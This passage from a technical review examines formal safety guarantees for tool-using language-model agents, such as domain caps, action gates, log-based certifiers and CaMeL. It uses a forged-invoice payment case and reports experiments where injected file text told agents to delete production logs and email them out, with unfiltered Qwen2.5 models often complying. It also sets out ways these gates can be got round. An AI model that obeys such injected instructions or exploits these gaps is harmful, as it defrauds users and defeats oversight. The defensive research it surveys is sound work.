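The constant $c$ comes from assuming that a reply's influence on later ones shrinks by a factor $\beta$ at every step. For a simple chain, $c = 1+\alpha/(1-\beta)$, where $\alpha \le 1$ measures how sensitive the later replies are. With $\beta=0.7$ and $\alpha=1$, $c$ is about 4.3. After ten tool calls, the theorem's 95% confidence bound on how far the total exceeds its average is 33, although the total itself cannot exceed 10. At the measured average of about 0.5 per step, the bound on the total falls below the largest possible total only after about 450 calls.

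The experiments use a much smaller allowance, tailored to geometric decay. Over ten calls, Qwen2-7B reached an average total distortion of about 5.3, and the published envelope was 9.15. The stated formula gives an allowance of about 8.1. Adding that to the measured average would put the envelope at 13.4, again above the maximum. The runs staying inside the published envelope therefore only weakly supports the theory.

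Much of the average distortion of 0.5 per step may be harmless rewording. The fact-matching part of the measure penalises every paraphrase, while the embedding part treats rewordings as close, and Fan and colleagues report that shifting all the weight to embeddings cut the distortion by about 80%. Conversely, one wrong digit in an account number hardly changes the total distortion but makes the payment wrong. A bound on $D(T)$ therefore does not bound the correctness of the final output.

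For an invoice, the decay assumption is the weakest part. With $\beta=0.7$, a reply keeps less than 5% of its influence after nine steps, but the agent needs the account number from its first call to make its last one. Xu and colleagues found that agents often pass on altered information without noticing the change, so a false value can reach the end of a run undiminished. Fan and colleagues measured a decay rate of 0.68 to 0.71, but their test program made each query depend on the earlier ones with probability 0.7, so the measured rate may only reflect that setting.

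The theory assumes random errors and tools that always return the same reply to the same query, and it does not model an attacker. Its practical advice is still sensible. It recommends that the agent return to authoritative sources at regular intervals, about every nine steps at this decay rate. This protects the invoice only if the thief cannot alter those sources.

### Three layers in place of many steps

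Bensalem and colleagues propose a chain with three factors, one for each kind of safety, regardless of how many steps the agent takes. Each layer has a contract that guarantees a stated property with a stated probability if a stated assumption holds, and that property is the next layer's assumption. This is a position paper with illustrative numbers and no experiments.

In the paper's example, a care robot has to visit three rooms and bring water if a resident needs it. A user layer checks the plan against the request and the rules before the robot looks at anything, and rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours. An operational layer checks whether the system has a certificate for the situation, and blocks one room because of a clinical procedure. A functional layer enforces limits during movement, and stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

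The argument for three separate layers is that the rules are known in advance, the state of the corridor only after the sensors have reported, and the resident's movement only while the robot drives. This is a good reason for a robot to check at several moments. Since nothing moves when an agent pays invoices, the need for the third layer is less obvious there.

If $p_U$ is the user layer's success rate and the other two rates are conditional on the earlier layers having held, the probability that the whole system is safe is

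$$\Pr[\text{safe}] \;=\; p_U \cdot p_{O\mid U} \cdot p_{F\mid OU}.$$

Multiplying three rates of 0.99 gives 0.97, far better than the 0.36 from multiplying twenty rates of 0.95. But the number of steps still matters, because the functional layer has to hold throughout the run. If it checks 20 tool calls, it needs a rate of about 0.9995 on each to reach 0.99 overall.

Another of the paper's formulas is wrong. It adds the layers' success rates, subtracts 2, and adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together. The paper presents the result as a lower bound on safety, but the pair terms subtract too much risk. For Li's pipeline B, the formula gives a safety of at least 31%, when the true value is 4%. The formula is valid without the pair terms, as is the product of conditional rates.

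Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are hard to estimate. An error of four percentage points in one conditional rate carries over directly to the final figure. If several layers use the same language model, one fault can defeat them together. They argue that this makes the bounds pessimistic but not invalid, because positively correlated failures concentrate in fewer runs. With three layers, positive correlation between pairs does not guarantee that fewer runs fail. In pipeline B, every pair is positively correlated, but 96% of runs still fail, compared with 87.5% for independent steps.

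They also suggest using a different model in each layer, though they expect some correlation to remain. Li's results suggest that a lot may remain. On the dataset with correlated failures, the correlation was 0.51 whether one model did both steps or two different models did, and some inputs were hard for every model.

The proposal would apply better to perturbations if its contracts tolerated small violations. If the input departs from a layer's assumption by at most $\varepsilon$, the guarantee should weaken in proportion instead of lapsing. This requires a measure of distance, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that no suitable one exists for language models. A perturbation budget defined by meaning faces the same obstacle.

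The chain rule's condition is easier to meet for some layers than for others. A user layer that relies on a language model to interpret the request can be misled by what the model has read, so its rate has to hold for every history. A rule in ordinary code that blocks any payment above the purchase order does not use the history, so its rate is the same in every state that earlier steps can leave, provided the thief cannot alter the purchase order.

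## Guarantees enforced outside the model

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 rely entirely on such checks outside the model for their guarantees. They treat the model as untrusted because an attacker may control whatever it proposes, and they bound what may leave the system.

### A cap on each forbidden reply

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, limit the probability that a model writes text outside its intended domain, as when a health chatbot explains how to commit tax fraud. Their system, VALID, uses two models. The main model reads the prompt $x$ and proposes a reply $y$ with probability $p(y\mid x)$. A much smaller guide model, trained only on text from the domain, assigns the reply a probability $g(y)$ without seeing the prompt. If $y$ has $N$ tokens, VALID returns it only when

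$$p(y\mid x) \;\le\; 2^{kN}\, g(y),$$

where $k$ is a setting that the operator chooses. Otherwise the main model tries again, up to $R$ times in total, and then the system abstains.

The proof takes two steps. On a single try, the system returns $y$ only if the main model proposes it and it passes the test, so this happens with probability at most $2^{kN}g(y)$. Over $R$ tries the probability is at most

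$$R\cdot 2^{kN}\, g(y),$$

and $x$ does not appear in this cap. For an agent, $x$ is the whole history, including every tool output. The cap therefore holds for one forged invoice or for ten, and it needs no perturbation budget. The probability that a run ends with the reply $y$ is an average over all the histories the run can produce, so it cannot exceed the cap either. The cap is also a calculation, not an estimate from test runs, so it has no confidence level.

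With $k=1$ and one try, a 20-token reply whose tokens each have probability 0.01 under the guide is output with probability at most about $10^{-34}$. If each token has probability 0.5, the cap is 1 and doesn't restrict the reply, as intended for text from the domain.

One test used medical questions as the domain, Llama-3-8B as the main model, and a guide with 184 million parameters. With a cap of $10^{-5}$ on every reply in a collection of answers about other subjects, VALID wrongly rejected 15% of medical replies. The score on PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions, fell from 73.4% without the filter to 66.7% at this cap and 47.7% at a cap of $10^{-10}$.

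The guarantee caps the probability of each forbidden reply separately, so the total can still be high. If an attacker can phrase a harmful answer in 100,000 ways, a cap of $10^{-5}$ on each phrasing allows a total probability of 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the total is intractable because nobody can list all forbidden texts, so they certify the largest single cap on a finite test collection instead. They suggest a cap of about $10^{-9}$ for a system that answers ten requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden reply a year. At that cap, one particular reply could appear about once every three years, but 1,000 forbidden replies could together appear about 315 times a year.

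The guide also scores a reply without its question. Emde and colleagues give the example "Once a year", which is a good answer to a question about tax returns but a bad one to a question about showering. This is a serious limit for invoices, because "Yes, 4,800 euros" and "Yes, 48,000 euros" are both ordinary accounting replies. If the guide was trained on neither the supplier's account number nor the thief's, it gives both about the same tiny probability, so a cap that blocks the thief's number also blocks the supplier's.

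### Every plausible version of a record

CAGE, the gate by Delattre and colleagues, bounds actions instead of text, under its joint budget of wrong labels and numerical drift.

In one example, an agent proposes to approve a transaction whose record lists a risk score of 0.46 and a credit check as the source of the score. The policy allows approval up to a score of 0.60 after a credit check and up to 0.52 after a sanctions screening. The source label may be out of date, and the true score may be up to 0.10 higher.

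| What may be wrong | Highest possible score | Strictest limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.46 | 0.60 | passes |
| the score | 0.56 | 0.60 | passes |
| the source label | 0.46 | 0.52 | passes |
| both | 0.56 | 0.52 | fails |

A system that checks the score and the label separately would approve the transaction, while CAGE refers it to a person. The same happens for every score above 0.42 and up to 0.50. In general, if the two limits differ by $\Delta$ and the score may drift by $\eta$, the range of scores that pass both separate checks but fail the joint one has width $\min(\Delta,\eta)$, which is 0.08 here.

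CAGE checks for label errors and numerical drift together. It lists every combination of labels within the error budget, which gave 8 to 18 combinations when one label could be wrong, and tests each under the worst numerical drift. If the policy is a set of linear rules $w\cdot x \le b$, a rule holds for every drift of size up to $\eta$ exactly when $w\cdot x+\eta\lVert w\rVert_2 \le b$. This check takes less than a microsecond and certifies the policy itself.

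When a policy exists only as past decisions, as many do, CAGE trains a gate on those decisions. It certifies that the gate's answer stays the same for every perturbation within the budget, either by limiting how fast the gate's score can change or by randomized smoothing. The certificate does not show that the gate has learned the right policy. In a test that used real fraud labels as the policy, an attacker got about 48% of fraudulent transactions through an ordinary gate, 41% through the certified gate with a limited rate of change, and 4.4% through the smoothed one.

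Delattre and colleagues also tested CAGE on 10,000 records with the statistics of real card transactions. Of these, 6,032 were safe as stated but unsafe for some other record within the budget. The exact policy, applied only to the stated record, allowed all 6,032, a 32-billion-parameter language model acting as judge allowed 92%, and the version of CAGE that reads the policy directly allowed none. They also tested French social-housing rules, where the income limit depends on the zone, and 1,773 applications passed separate checks but failed the joint one. A gate that looked only at the stated record granted all of these applications, while CAGE granted none.

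This safety comes with many referrals. On ordinary traffic, CAGE with an executable policy allowed 57% of card transactions and 46% of decisions in a telemetry dataset, while the trained gates allowed between 2% and 14%. Some referrals are unavoidable, because any gate that is safe for the whole budget must refuse actions whose record lies closer to the limit than the permitted drift.

### Where the error budget comes from

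The guarantee depends on the true record lying within the budget. Delattre and colleagues tested this by injecting seven kinds of fault into the software that assembles records, 4,000 times each. Every fault the budget is meant to cover changed exactly one label, and the 95th percentile of the numerical drift was between 0.079 and 0.095. They therefore set the budget at one wrong label and a drift of 0.10. Two other faults, swapped fields and colliding record keys, changed no label but moved the numbers by more than 0.10, so other checks have to catch them. Combining several faults changed two labels and, in rare cases, three.

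The result is a worst-case guarantee over a budget that comes from a percentile. If the policy is executable,

$$\Pr[\text{an unsafe action is allowed}] \;\le\; \Pr[\text{the true record is outside the budget}],$$

and the right-hand side is an ordinary failure rate that can change after deployment.

Stale data had the largest effect. For the same payment card, the 95th percentile of drift passed 0.10 once the data were about ten seconds old. As the experimenters let the gate accept older records, the share of unsafe actions it allowed rose from 1.8% to 7.1%, although no action was unsafe for a record within the budget. They recommend recomputing the numbers immediately before the decision. An accounts department can do this for a bank balance but not for a signed paper contract, though this limitation matters less because a contract rarely changes within ten seconds.

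The certificate also doesn't cover which action the agent proposes. Hidden text in an invoice cannot change the gate's decision on a given action, because the gate doesn't take that text as input, but it can make the agent propose a different action that is also allowed.

### Bounding a whole run from logs

Baheri and Wei put a bound on the risk over a complete run. Their filter sits between the model and its tools. Instead of the transcript, it uses a state made up of the truth values of a few yes-or-no facts, called predicates. In their file-system test, the predicates record whether the agent is in a protected directory, can write there, has obtained confirmation, and has already issued a destructive call. The possible calls come from a fixed list that includes halt, which passes the case to a person.

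The certifier computes the bound as follows:

1. From the logs of earlier runs, count how often each call in each state led to each next state. The certifier decides how many uses of each call to count before looking at the logs, because a number chosen afterwards could depend on the outcomes.
2. Put an error bar around each estimated set of probabilities. If a call has too few logged uses, assume that it could lead to any of its possible next states with any probability.
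3. Work backwards from the end of the run to find the highest probability of harm that any sequence of permitted calls could produce.
4. Forbid calls one at a time until that probability, seen from the start of the run, is within the chosen limit.

For a call with $m$ possible next states and $n$ counted uses, among $K$ pairs of state and call, the error bar is

$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{(2^m-2)\,K}{\delta}}.$$

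The true probabilities may differ from the estimates by a total of $\beta$, so the certifier may have to move a probability of up to $\beta/2$ to the most dangerous next state. The backward calculation is

$$V_j(s)=\max_{a}\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{s'} q(s')\,V_{j-1}(s'),$$

where $V_j(s)$ bounds the probability of harm in the next $j$ calls, $a$ ranges over the permitted calls and $q$ over the probabilities within the error bars. The value is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after a halt. Control engineers call this worst-case value iteration.

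Suppose a call can end either safely or in harm, and all 4,000 counted uses ended safely. With 50 pairs of state and call and 95% confidence overall, $\beta$ is 0.062, so the certifier can only bound the chance of harm at 3.1% per use. Over ten uses, this bound grows to 27%. Lowering the bound to 1% per use takes about 38,000 counted uses. If the uses were independent, an exact binomial bound at the same confidence would give 0.17% from the same 4,000, so the certifier's error bars are very conservative for rare events.

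### One bound for every model

The calculation assumes the worst sequence of calls, so the bound holds whichever model chooses them. The same certificate covers a new model, an error-prone one, or one hijacked by a hidden instruction, and the department can change providers without new tests. This removes the main difficulty with the chain rule, because the bound already covers every history that earlier steps can produce.

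Enforcing the guarantee outside the model does not fully solve the problem of altered tool outputs. The certificate covers a forged document's influence on which call the model proposes, but the document can also influence the predicates. If a letter from the attacker makes the software record "supplier confirmed", the filter works from a false state. Forged confirmations also change how often a read leads to "confirmed", so the frequency in the logs is out of date. The predicates therefore have to come from sources that the attacker can't influence.

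Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. With 12,000 logged runs, the certified risk was 7.2% and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. They repeated the procedure on 100 sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified risk. The filter in the first test forbade half of the available moves.

In the file-system test, the filter was built from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A simpler filter that treated the estimated probabilities as exact certified zero risk, but an adversary caused harm every time. The filter with error bars forbade 4.2% of state-call pairs, and the adversary could not cause harm.

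They then put language models behind the same filter without rebuilding it. Seven controllers, the scripted agent and three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 at two temperatures each, ran 150 episodes apiece. In about 30% of episodes, the first file the agent read contained an instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. These are the results for five of the seven:

| Controller | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter | Task done without filter | Task done with filter |
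|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

None of the 1,050 filtered episodes was unsafe, which bounds the average unsafe rate of the seven controllers at 0.29% with 95% confidence. The 3B model tended to change permissions before asking for confirmation. It improved because, when the filter refused that call and asked the model again, it went back and asked for confirmation. The 1.5B model always began with a forbidden call and never finished the task.

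### When the state leaves something out

The certificate relies on the Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and call. This assumption fails when the predicates omit a fact that matters. For example, if no predicate records that the supplier's bank details changed last week, the filter treats a payment to the new account like any other.

Baheri and Wei checked the assumption by testing whether the state before the current one helps to predict the next state. With the full list of predicates, it helped in none of the 15 cases they could test in the file system. After they deleted the confirmation predicate, it helped in 4 of 7 cases. The test can expose a bad list of predicates, but passing it does not prove that a list is complete. Anyone who adds a predicate because of the test needs fresh logs for the certificate.

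They also prove how much a limited violation can weaken the guarantee. If the rest of the history can change the probabilities of the next state by a total of at most $\lambda$, the certifier can widen every error bar by $\lambda$, and the bound on a run of $T$ calls rises by at most $T\lambda/2$. The largest difference they measured in the file system was 0.08, and chance alone would often produce a larger one. But allowing for a real difference of that size over ten calls could add up to 40 percentage points to the risk bound, so a few missing facts can make the certificate vacuous.

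### Plans and labels

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is another way to limit the influence of tool outputs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted documents and extracts values from them, but it cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

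The hidden line about a revised total on the invoice cannot add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads it, but it can still change the value that the second model extracts. More generally, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that an attacker can do damage through corrupted values while the agent follows the approved plan exactly. The payment policy therefore has to refuse an account number labeled "invoice" unless another source confirms it.

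*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, but this is a benchmark result, not a certificate. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that no theorem shows that CaMeL's labels catch every flow of information, and it describes two leaks. In one, the interpreter marks a variable as secret only when the program assigns it a value, so a program can reveal a secret through an assignment it skips. The paper also reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

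Their own system has such a theorem, verified with the proof checker Lean. The theorem establishes probabilistic noninterference, which roughly means that if a program's output is labeled "trusted", untrusted inputs cannot change the probabilities of the different outputs, apart from whether the run finishes. If alterations cannot change the distribution of the output and every run finishes, the worst success rate over the whole budget equals the success rate on honest documents, and 299 clean runs are enough to certify 99%.

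The condition is hard to satisfy for payments. The amount and the account must come from sources that the department labels as trusted, such as its own list of suppliers. The theorem gives no protection if that label is wrong. If the program needs a value from the invoice, someone has to relabel it explicitly, and the theorem then no longer protects the payment from a false value. On the banking tasks, the system matched CaMeL without its policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

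*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) also avoids assumptions about how good the model is. It compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the reference agent would not also reveal. According to one theorem, this holds if, by the first untrusted read, the monitor has permanently withdrawn every tool that an injected instruction could call. The theorem assumes that each injection makes only one call and that the model's decision about when to obey does not depend on secrets.

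An agent that has to pay after reading an invoice must keep its payment tool, so it would need some form of approval. Dongol shows that if a person approves "the next message", an injected message can use up the approval before the intended one is sent. Approving the exact content prevents this, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn something. The proofs cover only data leaks, so they exclude attacks like the forged invoice, which make an agent act without leaking anything.

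### Proofs about each action

The gate in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* attaches a machine-checked proof to each action. Every tool has a precondition, such as "the file is in the permitted folder and belongs to this user", and a postcondition. When the model proposes an action, Lean checks the precondition before the action runs and the postcondition afterwards. The state at the end of each action must match the state at the start of the next, so the proofs combine into one proof for the whole run.

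This handles the composition problem without probabilities, since no step that passes can violate its rule. The hard part is then writing the rules. In one test of a file-management agent, GPT-5 refused almost all injected instructions, so the experimenters inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the agent's runs. The gate blocked 12, and a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. Neither blocked any of six legitimate destructive actions.

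None of the six unsafe actions that got through violated a rule. Five were deletions within the limit of five, and the gate stopped the sixth deletion. The other moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files had no condition on the date. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* distinguishes computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated specification, from semantic verification, which would show that the output is correct about the world. It attempts only computational verification.

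CAGE and the certificate from logs share this dependence on rules, but they handle uncertainty about the data differently. The proof gate checks only the recorded state. If the recorded owner of a file is wrong, the proof is still valid, but the action may be unsafe. CAGE would also check nearby records. According to Delattre and colleagues, CaMeL and CAGE each block a case that the other allows.

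Some rules also concern the order of actions, such as "open a ticket, and resolve it before you finish". A policy that checks one call at a time cannot easily express them. Nikolaou and colleagues add a step to CaMeL that checks the whole plan against such rules before the agent calls any tool. When a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns an example of the violation, which the planning model can use to repair the plan. The check may reject some safe plans because it treats every loop as if it could run any number of times.

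### Gates that fail when combined

A payment system with several gates can fail even when each gate works. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which a policy gate approves a transfer of 5,000 to "merchant 9". A second program looks up the merchant's bank account, enters the attacker's account number instead, and signs the result. The payment system confirms that the signature is valid and the transaction type is approved, but it has no proof that the account belongs to the merchant the gate approved.

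Zheng and Yang, who run the security company ZAST.AI, propose carrying signed evidence for every change from the first request to the payment. In 2,560 scripted attacks, the complete system allowed no harmful payments or other harmful effects, while the best incomplete combination of controls allowed a harmful effect in 65.6% of attacks. Zheng and Yang state that these are conformance tests, not estimates of real attack rates. The signed evidence also does not show that a trusted directory lists the right account.

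The proofs for a gate may not cover the version that was tested. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that cuts off the paths by which untrusted data could cause an unsafe effect, and checks each effect against the user's request. The proofs cover a version in which every cut stays in place, but all the experiments use one that can restore calls the first check blocked and run repaired calls without checking them again. An adaptive attacker reached none of 30 forbidden targets, which bounds that attacker's success rate at about 9.5% with 95% confidence, but only for the tested version.

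### Allowed and still wrong

A run can end in a forbidden action, a referral, an allowed but wrong result, or the right result, so

$$\Pr[\text{right}] = 1-\Pr[\text{forbidden}]-\Pr[\text{referred}]-\Pr[\text{allowed but wrong}].$$

Gates bound the first of the three subtracted terms. The other two can be large, as CAGE's referrals and the tasks left unfinished under Baheri and Wei's filter show.

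The department can shrink the last term by writing stricter rules, such as checks against the supplier list and the purchase order. But if the supplier delivered only half the chairs, paying 4,800 euros would be wrong even though it passes both checks. Catching this error requires a delivery record and a rule that checks the payment against it. Each further kind of error requires its own rule and trustworthy source, and the two-world limit applies to the gate's sources as well as the agent's.

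An agent's text is harder to control than its payments. The user originally asked whether the invoice may be paid and for how much, and a gate on the payment tool never checks the answer. If the agent replies "yes, 48,000 euros" and a clerk makes the transfer, no gate has failed. Narisetty and colleagues list misleading summaries among the harms that gates on actions don't cover, and note that CaMeL explicitly leaves them out of scope. A program can treat the answer as a typed action and check the amount and account before anyone sees them. A free-text explanation of why the invoice is in order is covered only by the cap on out-of-domain replies, which doesn't apply to a false explanation in good accounting language because that is within the domain.

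Some tasks also require the agent to act on what a stranger wrote. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads an email and, if it is a meeting request, adds the meeting to the calendar. The action has to depend on the untrusted text, so no label or plan can exclude the text's influence. The usual solution is to ask the user for approval, but the user may be tired of approving requests and can be deceived by the same email.
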